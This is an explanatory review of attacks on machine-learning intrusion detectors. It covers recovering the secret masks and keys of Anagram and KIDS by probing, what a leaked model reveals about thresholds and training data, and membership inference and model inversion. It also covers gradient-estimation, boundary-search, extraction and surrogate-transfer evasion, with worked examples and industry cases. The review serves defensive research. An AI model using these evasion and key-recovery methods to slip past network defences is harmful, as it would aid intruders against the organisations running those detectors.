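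In tests on traffic to two of Columbia's web servers, the basic five-byte version of Anagram detected all the attacks while flagging about 0.006% of normal packets. A version that counted frequencies flagged 0.089%. Wang and colleagues then modified a blending-attack program from Fogla's group to pad packets with ordinary web addresses from the target site. Anagram still detected every attack, because code made up at least 15% to 20% of the sequences in each packet, but in the worst case it had to flag about 0.1% of normal packets to do so.

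Wang and colleagues also wanted sites to share Bloom filters. They argued that nobody could feasibly reconstruct the original content from them, because the hash functions can't be reversed and there are so many possible sequences. That may protect users' privacy, but an attacker with a filter of normal traffic can still look up each sequence in a planned attack and change the ones that aren't there. As with PAYL, keeping the content private doesn't keep the detector secret.

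To make such preparation harder, Wang and colleagues added a secret random mask that assigns each stretch of a packet to one of two parts. Anagram joins the stretches within each part, scores the two parts separately, and uses the higher score. Suppose a packet has 100 sequences, 20 of them new, and the threshold is 25%. Without a mask, the packet scores 20% and passes. If the mask puts 18 of the new sequences into a part with 50 sequences, that part scores 36% and Anagram raises an alert. An attacker who doesn't know the mask can't tell where to put the padding.

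Fogla and colleagues had also proposed randomness as a defence, an idea they credit to a personal communication from Stolfo. In their version, the detector counts pairs of bytes separated by a secret distance. They reported encouraging preliminary results but didn't analyse the idea in detail.

Masking had little effect on the average false-positive rate, but some masks did noticeably worse than others. Masking also doesn't solve what Wang and colleagues call extreme padding, in which an attacker puts one instruction in each packet and fills the rest with normal content. To detect this, they would have to lower the threshold until Anagram flagged 10% to 25% of all packets. They suggested sending the flagged traffic to a slower, closely monitored server instead of to an analyst. This could work for a website, but Anagram would then be a filter in front of another detector.

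### Kerckhoffs's principle and KIDS

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designers can't keep a widely used method secret for long, but users can replace a key after it leaks. Modern ciphers follow this principle, and anyone can read how they work.

Mrdovic and Perunicic (2008) applied the idea to intrusion detection. They proposed giving each installation of a detector its own secret key, so that installations would differ enough that an attacker without the key couldn't imitate normal traffic. *KIDS* (Mrdovic and Drazenovic, 2010), which describes a keyed intrusion detection system, cites Kerckhoffs directly. The system's method is public, and its key is a secret set of characters, called delimiters, that divide a packet's content into words. KIDS learns which words are normal and which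 ones follow each other.

The request "user=eva&id=7" splits into the words "user", "eva", "id" and "7" if the delimiters are "=" and "&", but into "us", "r=", "va&" and "d=7" if they are "e" and "i". Two installations with different delimiters can therefore learn different models from the same traffic. In principle, an attacker who doesn't know the delimiters can't choose padding that consists of normal words.

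### Recovering the secrets by probing

Both designs assume that the attacker can't learn the key. *Randomized Anagram revisited* (Pastrana, Orfila and colleagues, 2014) showed that someone who can submit packets to Anagram for a short time and see whether it flags them can recover the mask. Pastrana Portillo's doctoral thesis, *Attacks Against Intrusion Detection Networks* (2014), describes the procedure in detail.

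The attacker takes a normal packet and adds strange bytes to one stretch until Anagram flags it, then removes them one at a time until the packet passes again. One part of the packet is now just below the threshold. The attacker then adds a single strange byte and moves it along the packet. Anagram raises an alert only when the byte is in the part near the threshold. For instance, if positions 1 to 30 raise alerts and 31 to 50 don't, a border lies after position 30. The attacker repeats this for the other parts. Strange sequences already in a packet can hide a border, so the attacker uses several starting packets and takes a majority vote.

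Pastrana Portillo tested masks of 128 to 256 bytes with two to seven parts. With 40 packets voting, the attack recovered every two-part mask, the kind Wang and colleagues had tested, without error. For seven-part masks, the average error was 7%. The attack took 100 to 6,000 queries on average, and 40 seconds to two minutes on a dual-core computer.

*Randomized Anagram revisited* calls the mask "a double-edged sword" because an attacker who knows it can use it to evade the detector. At each border, Anagram joins two stretches that weren't next to each other, which creates unfamiliar sequences even in normal traffic. The operator has to raise the threshold to avoid false alarms. An attacker who knows the borders can place malicious content across them, so that Anagram splits a suspicious word and never checks it whole. The attacker can also use the extra tolerance from the higher threshold.

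The thesis illustrates this with a small script that opens a pop-up window in a visitor's browser. Scores can exceed 1 because sequences from known attacks count five times.

| Version of the attack | Score without a mask | Score with a mask |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Ordinary padding | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Padding arranged around the mask | 0.60 | 0.38 |

Without a mask, a score of 0.45 was still high enough for an alert. With a mask, the threshold was 0.55, so the version in the last row passed easily, but ordinary padding also scored below 0.55. By these figures, the attacker could have evaded the masked detector without knowing the mask, because the mask had forced the threshold up. Pastrana Portillo doesn't discuss this, and a single example can't show how often it happens, but it strengthens the case against this kind of randomisation.

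Tapiador, Orfila and colleagues (2015) found in *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System* that an attacker who gets feedback on test requests can recover the detector's secret key with few queries. They considered two kinds of attacker and concluded that KIDS lacks the security its designers claimed.

A simplified example shows why recovering the key might be easy. Suppose an attacker has found two pieces of text that KIDS accepts as normal words, joins them with one character, and submits the result. If the character is a delimiter, KIDS splits the text into the two familiar words; otherwise it processes the text as one long word that is probably new to it. Testing each of the 256 possible byte values this way would reveal the whole key in about 256 queries.

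All these attacks need feedback, which Apruzzese and colleagues consider hard to get from a detector inside someone else's network. Pastrana Portillo suggests that a hired auditor might have temporary access to the detector, or that an insider could report which packets raised alerts, but doesn't claim that the attack is feasible in practice. A leaked copy of the detector that included the mask would reveal it directly. Even with a sealed copy, whose owner can't look inside, an attacker could probe it privately for as long as necessary. If every customer's copy used the same mask, recovering it from one copy would reveal it for all of them.

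### What a detector's key would need

A key can protect a detector the way it protects a cipher only if there are too many possible keys to try. A common cipher key has 128 bits, which allows about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities. For Anagram's mask, Wang and colleagues give 100 bytes as an example length and require each stretch to have at least 10 bytes, because shorter ones break up too many normal sequences. Those rules allow fewer than 4.5 million ways to divide a packet into two parts, which corresponds to a key of about 22 bits. An attacker with the rest of the model could test a planned packet against every division on an ordinary computer and choose a version that passes under most of them.

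A large number of possible keys doesn't protect a detector if an attacker can work out the key piece by piece. KIDS has 2²⁵⁶ possible sets of delimiters, but in the simplified attack, each query reveals whether one character belongs to the set. With a good cipher, an almost correct key is no more useful than a random one, and an attacker who can encrypt any message still learns nothing practical about the key. It's hard to give a detector this kind of protection, because a small, harmless change to a normal request should usually leave its score about the same. Otherwise, the detector would raise constant false alarms. But if scores change gradually, an attacker can find the threshold and explore what moves a packet across it, as in the attack on Anagram.

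Detectors with different keys must also make different decisions about attacks. If two keys produce detectors that accept nearly the same traffic, an attacker can use an attack prepared against one to evade the other. Detectors may become more alike as training data grows, since those that have all learned what normal traffic looks like may classify most packets the same way. But every key has to produce an accurate detector, which limits how much the detectors can differ.

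Finally, the operator should be able to replace a key with little work. In KIDS, changing the delimiters changes the words, so the operator has to retrain the model. In Anagram, the operator can keep the model and change only the mask. Pastrana Portillo suggests using a new random mask for every packet, which would stop the probing attack because the attacker would learn nothing about the next packet's mask from the answer about the current one.

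Suppose a blended packet passes with 20% of the possible masks, and an attack needs five similar packets. With one fixed mask, all five may well pass together, so the attack could succeed about 20% of the time. With a new mask for each packet, the chance that all five pass is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. An attack that fits into one packet would still get through 20% of the time. Pastrana Portillo didn't measure how changing the mask for each packet would affect detection, and doing so wouldn't solve the problem of the higher threshold.

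The two designs also differ in what defenders could safely share. The KIDS model depends on its key, and someone who can read its list of normal words can look for characters that never occur inside them. Most of those characters will be delimiters, so defenders who share the model more or less share the key too. With Anagram, a group could share one Bloom filter while each member generated its own mask. A leak of the filter would then reveal what all of them consider normal, but none of their masks. How much this would protect them depends on how much harder it is to make a packet that passes under most masks than one that passes under a known mask. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Pastrana Portillo measured that difference.

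## What a copy of the model reveals

Most detectors have no secret key, so anyone with a copy has everything the detector uses to decide. A small decision tree can be read as a set of rules. A neural network's weights are hard to interpret, but anyone who has them can still run the network and calculate its gradients. Some model files also contain pieces of the training traffic.

### Features, thresholds and blind spots

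The model file alone shows how many inputs the model takes, and a model with 77 inputs probably relies on a different monitoring program from one with 13. A decision tree also shows which inputs don't matter. In the smallest tree that Preuveneers and Joosen trained, 11 of the 13 features never affect the result. If the preprocessing code comes with the model, it gives the exact definition of each feature. Code that rescales features to run from 0 to 1 normally also stores each feature's smallest and largest values in the training data, such as the length of the longest connection.

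The model file contains the thresholds for a tree's comparisons, but the threshold for raising an alert may be in the operator's settings. An attacker who doesn't know whether alerts start at 0.60 or 0.80 can aim for a score of 0.30, which takes a larger change to the traffic. This uncertainty hardly matters with a very small tree, because a tree that makes two comparisons in a row has at most four leaves and so can give at most four different scores.

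The decision boundary of a neural network or a large forest is too complicated to read, so someone with a copy of the model has to compute it with gradients or an exact search. In *Balancing Transparency and Risk*, a review of the dangers of publishing models, Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2023) note that adversarial attacks are still possible to some extent without full access, but harder.

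A copy also helps an attacker find attacks the detector doesn't cover. If the model sorts attacks into types, its labels show which types it covers. Preuveneers and Joosen's sharing template also records when the owner created the model, so a holder can tell which attack techniques are too recent for it to have learned. The holder can also run many recorded attacks through the model and see which ones pass. Zaro's transformer, for example, missed most flows from attack families it hadn't trained on. An attacker who finds a gap like this can use an attack the detector already misses without disguising it.

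### Testing in private

On a live network, every failed attempt at evasion can raise an alert. Suppose an attacker fails 500 times before finding a version that passes, and each failure has an independent 1% chance of prompting an analyst to act. The chance that no analyst acts on any of them is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. With a copy of the detector, the attacker can make these attempts on their own machine, where the defender has no log of them. At 1,000 versions a second, they could test about 86 million in a day.

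These private tests cover only the model, not the other defences on the victim's network. The copy may also differ from the detector in use, because an organisation that receives a shared model can train it further on its own traffic.

### The 935-byte reply

Preuveneers and Joosen give an example of what an attacker can learn by reading a model. They used one day of traffic from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, during which two attack tools, HOIC and LOIC, flooded a server. The traffic contained 6,841,238 flows, of which 1,082,442 were attacks. They trained their models on 80% of the flows and tested them on the rest.

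The small tree reached an F1 of 0.99996. The formula for F1 is

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of attacks flagged, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed attacks. The test data contained about 216,500 attacks, so this score allows for only about 17 errors of both kinds together.

Anyone who reads the tree can see that it classifies a flow as benign if the server's reply contains more than 935 bytes. To confirm this, Preuveneers and Joosen sent the same web request that HOIC sends and recorded it once with the usual reply and once with a slightly larger one. When they ran both recordings through Zeek, the tree flagged only the first.

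They also tested the altered traffic on four other models. The error counts below for the tree and the neural network are calculated from their F1 scores.

| Model | Accuracy | False alarms | Flow with the larger reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, depth 2 | F1 0.99996 | At most about 17 | Passed as benign |
| Random forest, 20 trees | 0.99999 in cross-validation | Fewer than the tree | Passed as benign |
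| One-class support vector machine | F1 0.68, accuracy 85.2% | 202,272 | Flagged |
| Neural network | F1 0.99896, accuracy 99.97% | At most about 450 | Flagged |
| Autoencoder, 77 features | Reported as a curve | Depends on the threshold | Flagged |

The forest was more accurate than the tree, but the same change evades both. Both models learned from the same flows, and the attack tool probably kept requesting the same page and getting a reply of the same size, which would make reply size a shortcut for recognizing the attack. The forest's file is a hundred times as large as the tree's and much harder to read, but an attacker who had read the tree wouldn't need to read the forest.

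The support vector machine's success is weak evidence of robustness. It missed only about 23 attacks in the test data, but it raised so many false alarms that it might well have flagged the altered flow regardless of the attacker's changes. The autoencoder used different features and additional training data from other days, so its success may have nothing to do with the type of model.

Preuveneers and Joosen also fooled the neural network by slightly changing its 13 input numbers directly. They didn't create packets that would produce those numbers, so it isn't clear that an attacker could send such a flow. Still, the larger reply that the network caught was designed to evade the tree, so that result doesn't show how well the network would resist an attack designed against it.

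The traffic was staged and included only one type of attack. Preuveneers and Joosen present the models as illustrations and say that sharing the tree would be "rather naive". The attacker controls the size of the reply only indirectly. Preuveneers and Joosen supplied the larger reply themselves and suggest that a real attacker might get one by requesting a different page. This is probably easy on most websites, but may be impossible on a device that only sends short status messages. An attacker who happened to request a longer page would have evaded the tree without seeing it, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the copy helped.

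### What travels with the model

Files shared alongside a model can be more useful to an attacker than the model itself. In Preuveneers and Joosen's system, a member who finds an attack that the model misses can upload the recorded packets and mark them as a false negative. Anyone who obtains this recording has traffic that evades the detector, without needing to calculate it from the model. Preuveneers and Joosen consider such examples too sensitive to publish, and their system encrypts shared files so that only authorised members can open them.

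A recording marked as a false positive contains harmless traffic from somebody's network, possibly including internal addresses and the content of unencrypted messages. Members can also tag a model with the threats they have found against it, such as evasion or poisoning. An intruder who saw these tags would know which weaknesses to look for first.

A MISP entry can contain a link to a model instead of the file itself. Preuveneers and Joosen point out that whoever runs the server hosting the file may then learn the address, and possibly the organisation, of each analyst who downloads it.

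Organisations that don't want to share recordings of their traffic can train the common model further on it and share the updated model instead. The packets stay with their owner, but the model may still contain traces of them.

### Training data inside the file

Some models store training data directly. *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (Ateniese, Felici and colleagues, 2013) explains that a trained support vector machine consists of weights and a subset of its training samples, called support vectors. Preuveneers and Joosen's one-class model learned only from benign traffic, so its file contains the feature vectors of benign flows. At 8 bytes per number, a flow with 13 features takes up 104 bytes, so the 486,655-byte file has room for more than 4,000 flows. In a one-class model, support vectors lie on or outside the boundary around normal traffic, so they show an attacker roughly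 how unusual a flow can be before the detector flags it.

A random forest may hold enough information to reconstruct its training samples, even though it doesn't store them. *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset* (Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues, 2024) describes a reconstruction that uses the counts scikit-learn, a popular programming library, keeps of how many training examples of each class reached each point in a tree.

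Suppose a forest was trained on three malicious flows. One tree shows that two used TCP and one used UDP, and another shows that two were short and one was long. The long flow could have used either protocol, so two datasets fit these counts. If a third tree shows that the long flow used UDP, the only dataset that fits is two short TCP flows and one long UDP flow. Ferry and colleagues gave all such constraints to a solver, which searched for a dataset that fits every tree.

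In their tests, the solver reconstructed the training data without error from the deepest forests when every tree had learned from all the examples. By default, scikit-learn trains each tree on a random sample instead, and the attack still recovered most of the data. Gorgé, Ferry and colleagues then attacked forests trained with differential privacy, which adds noise to hide individual records, in *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (2025). Many still leaked substantial parts of their training data, and the only forests that fully resisted the attack were no more accurate than a model that always gives the same answer.

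These results don't carry over directly to intrusion detectors. Ferry and colleagues mostly used training sets of 100 records with 15 to 22 yes/no features, taken from census, credit and criminal-justice data. Preuveneers and Joosen's forest was trained on about 5.5 million flows, and its file is only 171,202 bytes, about a quarter of a bit per flow. That is far too little to reconstruct millions of varied flows, although a few rare flows that each have their own leaf might still be visible.

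### Membership inference

A membership inference attack tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) showed that this can work even when the attacker sees only the model's outputs. Models often respond differently to examples they trained on. For instance, a detector might give a malicious flow from its training data a score of 0.999 and a similar new flow only 0.93.

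The attacker learns what differences to look for by training imitations of the detector, called shadow models, on their own data. Since the attacker knows which records each shadow model was trained on, they can train another model to distinguish between the outputs for those records and the outputs for others.

A copy of the detector gives the attacker more information. *Privacy in Deep Learning* (2020), a survey, describes an attack that requires the model and its average loss on the training data. If the loss on a record is below that average, the record was probably in that data. Hintersdorf and colleagues note that someone with a copy can also observe what happens in a network's inner layers. Some researchers attribute the success of these attacks to overfitting, where a model does much better on its training examples than on new ones. But *Membership-Doctor* (2022), which compared nine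 attacks on six datasets, found that overfitting alone isn't enough for an attack to succeed.

Membership inference requires a record the attacker already has, so it can't uncover unknown traffic. But intruders can record their own attacks and test whether a company's model trained on them. If the model trained on flows from last month's break-in and labels them malicious, the company has probably noticed the break-in. Sandeepa, Siniarski and colleagues (2023), in *FL-TIA*, describe how someone with an anonymised recording of an attack could use membership inference to find out which organisation it came from. Both inferences are harder when traffic is repetitive. Thousands of flows from a flood can have the same feature vector, so a match shows only that the training data included a flow like the one tested.

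Few researchers have measured membership inference on intrusion detectors. Ayoubi, Blanc and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Benchmarking of Intrusion Detection Systems*, call the evaluation of these systems inconsistent and often inadequate, particularly for privacy attacks. *A Membership Inference and Adversarial Attack Defense Framework for Network Traffic Classifiers* (2024) used two traffic datasets and four models and reports a success rate of 64.9%, where guessing would give about 50%. The attack is weak if most of the records the attacker checks weren't in the training data. If only 1 in 100 of them was, and the attack is equally accurate for both kinds of record, fewer than 2% of the records it identifies as training data would actually be training data.

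*SecureDyn-FL* (2026) reports a higher accuracy, 82%, for a detector trained by ordinary federated learning. It describes the attack only briefly, but the attacker had access to the participants' updates, which can reveal more than the finished model.

### Which kinds of traffic a network carries

An attacker may care more about the kind of traffic a model was trained on than about any one flow. Ateniese and colleagues tried to tell from a model whether the web traffic in its training data had gone to Google's search engine. The model was a support vector machine that distinguished web traffic from DNS traffic, the lookups that turn website names into addresses. It wasn't an intrusion detector, but it used similar flow records from a real internet provider.

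In one experiment, researchers trained 70 classifiers, half with web traffic that went only to Google and half with no web traffic to Google. A decision tree then learned to distinguish the two groups by their support vectors, with 95.4% precision and 93.2% recall for the Google group. These figures are for individual support vectors, not whole classifiers, and an attacker could combine the results for all the vectors in one classifier's file. But a real organisation's traffic would be a mixture, which is harder to detect than the difference between all Google traffic and none.

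A similar attack on an intrusion detector might show which services an organisation uses. *Quantifying the Privacy Implications of High-Fidelity Synthetic Network Traffic* (2025), a paper on programs that generate artificial traffic, lists other sensitive information in network data. Addresses identify machines, details such as the packet counter in Atif and Ali's dataset can reveal operating systems or applications, and overall traffic patterns can show how a network is laid out. Removing addresses from the features, as Preuveneers and Joosen did, keeps a model from learning them directly but doesn't necessarily hide the other information.

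### Model inversion and shared updates

In model inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct training data without having a record to check. The attacker searches for the input that makes the model most confident in a chosen answer. In the best-known example, Fredrikson and colleagues recovered a recognisable picture of a person's face from a face-recognition system, using only the person's name and the system's confidence scores.

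With a copy of a neural detector, an attacker could start from a random feature vector and follow the gradient until the model scores it as almost certainly benign. The result might resemble a typical flow from the owner's network, or it might be a combination of numbers that no real flow has. Even a realistic result would probably be more like an average of many flows than a record of one, because a detector's benign class covers everybody's traffic, whereas a face-recognition model may have a separate class for each person.

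Individual flows are easier to recover from the updates that participants send during federated learning. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *FedDef*, studied a server that follows the rules but examines each update. In the simplest case, an update comes from a single flow. Each unit in the first layer of the network multiplies the features x by weights w and adds a number b, called the bias. The gradient for the weights is then the gradient for the bias times x, so the server can calculate

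x = (gradient for w) / (gradient for b)

If the gradient for the bias is 0.2 and those for two weights are 0.02 and 0.16, dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives the flow's features, 0.1 and 0.8. This doesn't work when an update combines several flows, because their gradients are mixed together. The server can instead guess a flow, calculate the update it would cause, and adjust the guess until that update matches the real one.

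In an example from KDD99, an old intrusion dataset, this guessing method correctly recovered a flow's duration, protocol, service and bytes received, but its value for bytes sent was more than twice the true value. The error hardly affected Chen and colleagues' similarity score, because both values were close to zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

The method became much less reliable as training progressed and the updates got smaller. On two datasets, it identified the correct label every time at the start of training but only 52% and 53% of the time at the end, which is little better than guessing between two labels. Chen and colleagues also made the task easier by testing reconstruction on updates from one, five or ten flows, while each update in their main training runs came from 1,000.

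They then used 100 recovered benign flows to train a program that generates new feature vectors. In most tests on updates from early in training, Kitsune accepted the output as normal. But the program started from random noise, and nothing ensured that its output corresponded to a working attack, so the test shows only that recovered traffic can help someone imitate normal flows.

Someone who obtains several versions of a model can also look for changes over time. Sandeepa and colleagues proposed doing this with the models organisations send during federated learning. The attacker captures one organisation's model at two times, gives both versions the same artificial flows, and compares their answers with those of reference models trained on known mixtures of attack and benign traffic. If Monday's version behaves like a reference model trained on 5% attack traffic and Tuesday's like one trained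 on 50%, the organisation probably came under attack in between.

Later versions might also show when the attack ended, and so how quickly the organisation responded. An organisation that publishes an updated detector after every incident could reveal a similar timeline even without federated learning, though Sandeepa and colleagues didn't test this.

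## What an attacker can do without a copy

A leaked copy of a detector does harm only if it lets an attacker do something they couldn't do without it. If 80% of an attacker's altered flows evade the detector with the copy and 60% without it, the leak accounts for 20 percentage points. The success rate without the copy depends on what the attacker can use instead. They might submit inputs to the running detector and learn from its outputs, or use those outputs to rebuild it. They might also train a substitute model and hope that traffic that evades it also evades the original.

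### Measuring a gradient from outside

PGD and similar attacks calculate gradients from the model's weights. An attacker who can see a detector's scores can instead estimate the gradient by submitting slightly different inputs and comparing their scores. Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) works this way.

Take the detector with two features again, which computes 3 × (packet rate) − 2 × (packet size) − 0.5. The attacker doesn't know this formula but can submit flows and read the scores. They start from the malicious flow with a rate of 0.6 and a size of 0.3. At a rate of 0.61 the detector returns 0.73, and at 0.59 it returns 0.67. The score changed by 0.06 while the rate changed by 0.02, so the weight on the rate must be 3. Two more queries give −2 for the packet size. In general, for feature i,

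effect of i ≈ [score(xᵢ + h) − score(xᵢ − h)] / 2h

where h is a small step and the other features stay the same. Each feature costs two queries, so a detector with 80 features takes 160 queries for one gradient and 1,600 for ten steps.

This can work even on decision trees, which have no useful gradient. In the tree described earlier, raising the average packet size from 90 to 91 bytes has no effect, but raising it to 130 crosses the threshold at 120 and changes the output.

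With enough queries, an attacker may not need a copy of the model. In Zaro's strongest tests, an attack that used only the models' scores worked better against both neural networks than PGD, which used their gradients.

HopSkipJump needs even less information, only the detector's final decision to alert or not. It starts from an input the detector already passes, such as a benign flow, and repeatedly halves the gap between that flow and the malicious one. Suppose both flows have a packet size of 0.3 and the benign flow has a rate of 0.2. The detector alerts at a rate of 0.40, passes 0.30 and then 0.35, and alerts at 0.375, so the boundary lies between 0.35 and 0.375.

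The attacker then submits many small random variations of a flow at the boundary. Variations with a lower rate or larger packets tend to pass, and the rest tend to raise alerts. Comparing the two groups shows roughly which direction lowers the score fastest. The attacker uses that direction to find a passing flow closer to the original, locates the boundary again, and repeats. Each answer is only a yes or no, so the attacker usually needs many more queries than if the detector returned scores.

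### A detector that doesn't answer

An attacker can learn a spam filter's decision by checking whether a message was delivered. A NIDS usually sends its alerts only to the defender's staff, so the attacker can't see the outputs that ZOO and HopSkipJump require.

Some organisations do let their detector block the traffic it flags, so a dropped connection can suggest to an attacker that their traffic was flagged. This sign is unreliable, because connections fail for other reasons and a firewall rule, not the model, may have caused the block. If a person has to review the alert first, the block may also come late. An attacker who has to wait a day after each query to see whether their address still works would need more than five months for the 160 queries in the example, and the operator may retrain the model in that time.

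Each query also has to be real traffic, so the attacker usually can't raise one feature by 0.01 without changing others. Every failed query can raise an alert.

*Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* rates the real-world feasibility of query attacks as low and lists their drawbacks as high cost, slowness and easy detection. It also notes that many published black-box attacks assume unlimited access to the detector's outputs. But it rates methods that search for the decision boundary as more feasible, which is hard to explain because they need those outputs too.

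### Rebuilding a detector from its answers

In model extraction, the attacker uses a model's outputs to build a copy of it. For the two-feature detector, three queries are enough. An input of (0, 0) returns −0.5, which is the constant. Inputs of (1, 0) and (0, 1) return 2.5 and −2.5, and subtracting the constant from each gives the weights, 3 and −2. A linear model with 80 features would take 81 queries. Neural networks and forests are harder to recover exactly, so the attacker collects many outputs and trains a model to imitate them. Once the imitation is good enough, the attacker can study it in private, as they would a leaked copy.

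An email filter made by the security company Proofpoint wrote its model's scores into message headers, the technical lines that most mail programs hide. According to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, researchers sent many emails through the filter, collected the scores, and trained a neural network to predict them from the words in a message. They searched this copy for words that raised or lowered the score, and used these findings to write emails that the real filter scored favourably.

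Proofpoint argued in its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) that this achieved little. The researchers had modelled an intermediate score, and the filter used that engine only against spam, not viruses. Proofpoint also updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most of its customers used the old engine alongside a newer one, whose scoring model changed in real time and differed for each recipient. The company rated the severity as low, at 3.7.

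Proofpoint had an interest in playing the problem down, but its point about updates is fair, because an extracted model represents the detector only as it was when it was queried. The fixes were also simple. Outsiders could obtain scores when an email to a nonexistent address bounced back with its headers, so Proofpoint advised customers to reject such mail earlier. Customers could also stop the filter from writing scores into the headers, which according to Proofpoint did not affect how well it worked.

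### Products that attackers can own

An attacker can buy a commercial detector and observe its output. In 2019, researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber examined Cylance's machine-learning antivirus product. According to MITRE ATLAS, they read Cylance's public talks and patents, then turned on detailed logging in their own copy of the product. The logs showed how a file's properties affected its score. They also revealed a second model that could override the first if it rated a file as good. The researchers got malware past the product by giving it some of the properties of known harmless files.

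In the post that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Skylight argued that anyone who understands a model and its features well enough could fool it consistently. CERT/CC, which coordinates the handling of software vulnerabilities, wrote that the method reportedly worked on about 85% of the malicious files tested, while the figure in Cylance's own tests was 50%. CERT/CC considered the effort required low in either case. BlackBerry (2019), Cylance's owner, replied that the bypass wasn't universal and affected one component in certain circumstances, and that it had already fixed the cloud-based part of the product.

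Even the lower figure is high for attackers who never received the model's weights or source code. But the method relied on an unusually detailed log and a second model with too much influence on the result, so it doesn't show that every product with a private model is this easy to fool.

Keeping the model on the vendor's servers may not prevent this either. MITRE ATLAS records a test of an antimalware product that computed features on the customer's machine and sent them to a model in the cloud. The researchers reverse-engineered the feature program, had the product label a collection of files, and trained a proxy model on those labels. They altered malware so that it evaded the proxy but kept its harmful content. Most of the altered files also evaded the real product.

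All these cases involve files or email, where an attacker can submit an input and see the result. They apply to a network detector if the attacker can run one privately. TrustedSec's *The Defensive Stack Is Exposed*, a blog post by a security firm, argues that attackers can get hold of such products anyway, and that language models are shortening the time it takes to understand them. If anyone can buy the detector, then, an attacker without a leaked model can still test a sealed copy without limit.

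An attacker can also steal a model that its owner never shared. In another MITRE ATLAS case, a red team (testers who play the attacker) logged in to a network with a valid account and copied the model file and its training data. They prepared evasive inputs offline and used them successfully against the live system. An intruder with this much access to a detector has other options, such as switching it off, but a stolen model lets them evade the detector while leaving it running.

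### Training a stand-in

An attacker who cannot see the detector's outputs can still train a surrogate model on their own data and craft adversarial examples against it. The attack works to the extent that these examples transfer, meaning that they also fool the detector. Models trained on similar traffic often learn similar, though rarely identical, decision boundaries.

Suppose the attacker's surrogate computes 2.5 × (packet rate) − 2.5 × (packet size) − 0.4, which resembles the real detector without matching it. Lowering the rate and raising the size by 0.08 each brings the malicious flow's score to −0.05 on the surrogate, which is low enough to evade it, but the real detector still scores the flow at 0.30 and raises an alert. Changing each feature by 0.15 evades both. The attacker doesn't know how much change the real detector requires, so they have to make a larger change than the surrogate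 requires, which may weaken the attack.

AVID's *Evasion of Deep Learning Detector for Malware C&C Traffic* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, describes an exercise of this kind at the security company Palo Alto Networks. The company's researchers tested a neural network that detects malware command traffic in web requests. They built a model from a published paper and trained it on data similar to that used for the production model. Its performance was similar to the production model's. They then altered malicious requests, queried the model, and adjusted the requests until the model no longer detected them.

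AVID gives no success rate and doesn't specify whether "the model" that the team finally evaded was the stand-in or the production model. The researchers were employees, so they knew what data the production model was trained on and could check that their stand-in performed like it. An outsider can read the same paper but has to guess at the data.

If the detector itself is public, an attacker does not need a stand-in. MITRE ATLAS describes researchers who downloaded a public model that recognises the domain names infected machines generate to find their controllers. The model caught more than 70% of the names from 16 malware families. After the researchers inserted one string into each name, it caught less than 25% from each family. Unlike many changes to flow features, this one is easy to make in practice, because the malware's author chooses how it generates names.

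### One surrogate against fifteen detectors

*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, September 2026) is the broadest recent test of transfer on flow records. It used 6.3 million flows from the Queensland dataset NF-UQ-NIDS. Alatawi used eight attacks, including FGSM, PGD, ZOO and HopSkipJump, to alter malicious flows until they evaded one neural network, the surrogate. Alatawi then gave the altered flows to 14 other detectors trained on the same data. Average recall over all 15 models, including the surrogate, fell from 0.87 to 0.67.

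This fall makes the attacks look weaker than they were. The lower figure covers 230,879 unaltered attacks and 205,224 altered ones together, and the models still caught most of the unaltered ones. Recall on the altered flows alone must have been about

(0.67 × 436,103 − 0.87 × 230,879) / 205,224 ≈ 0.44

so the models missed about 56% of them. The same calculation works for individual detectors, give or take a percentage point or two.

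| Detector | Recall, unaltered attacks | Recall, both together | Altered attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network used as surrogate | 0.92 | 0.57 | About 82% |
| Random forest | 0.97 | 0.65 | About 71% |
| XGBoost | 0.97 | 0.74 | About 52% |
| A second, simpler neural network | 0.91 | 0.80 | About 32% |
| LightGBM, another set of boosted trees | 0.98 | 0.87 | About 25% |

The 14 detectors other than the surrogate missed about 54% on average. The second neural network missed less than half as many as the random forest did, even though the surrogate was also a neural network. An attacker may therefore gain little from guessing the type of model correctly, and may still succeed after guessing wrongly.

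The choice of attack mattered at least as much. PGD, FGSM and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, had median success rates between 0.82 and 0.88 across the detectors. The saliency-map attack and one version of Carlini–Wagner had the lowest median rates. ZOO also transferred fairly badly, but it queried only the surrogate, so this result doesn't show how well it would work by querying the real targets.

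Alatawi altered flows only in feature space, without enforcing protocol rules, so some of the altered flows may be impossible to send. The attacker was also unusually well informed, because its surrogate used the same features and training data as the target models. Both choices probably raise the success rate above what an outsider would achieve.

### A defence that knew the attacks

Alatawi also tried to stop attacks from transferring between models. Combining several ordinary models didn't help. Attacks still succeeded 52% to 60% of the time, depending on how the models voted, and PGD succeeded 98% of the time. Training each model on adversarial examples reduced average success to 25%, and an ensemble of adversarially trained LightGBM models reduced it to 3%.

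The paper's abstract reports an improvement from 0.41 to 0.03, but its main text gives the starting figure as 0.56. The recall figures also imply 0.56, so 0.41 appears to be too low. The 0.03 is the average across eight attacks, with zero for seven of them and 0.27 for ZOO.

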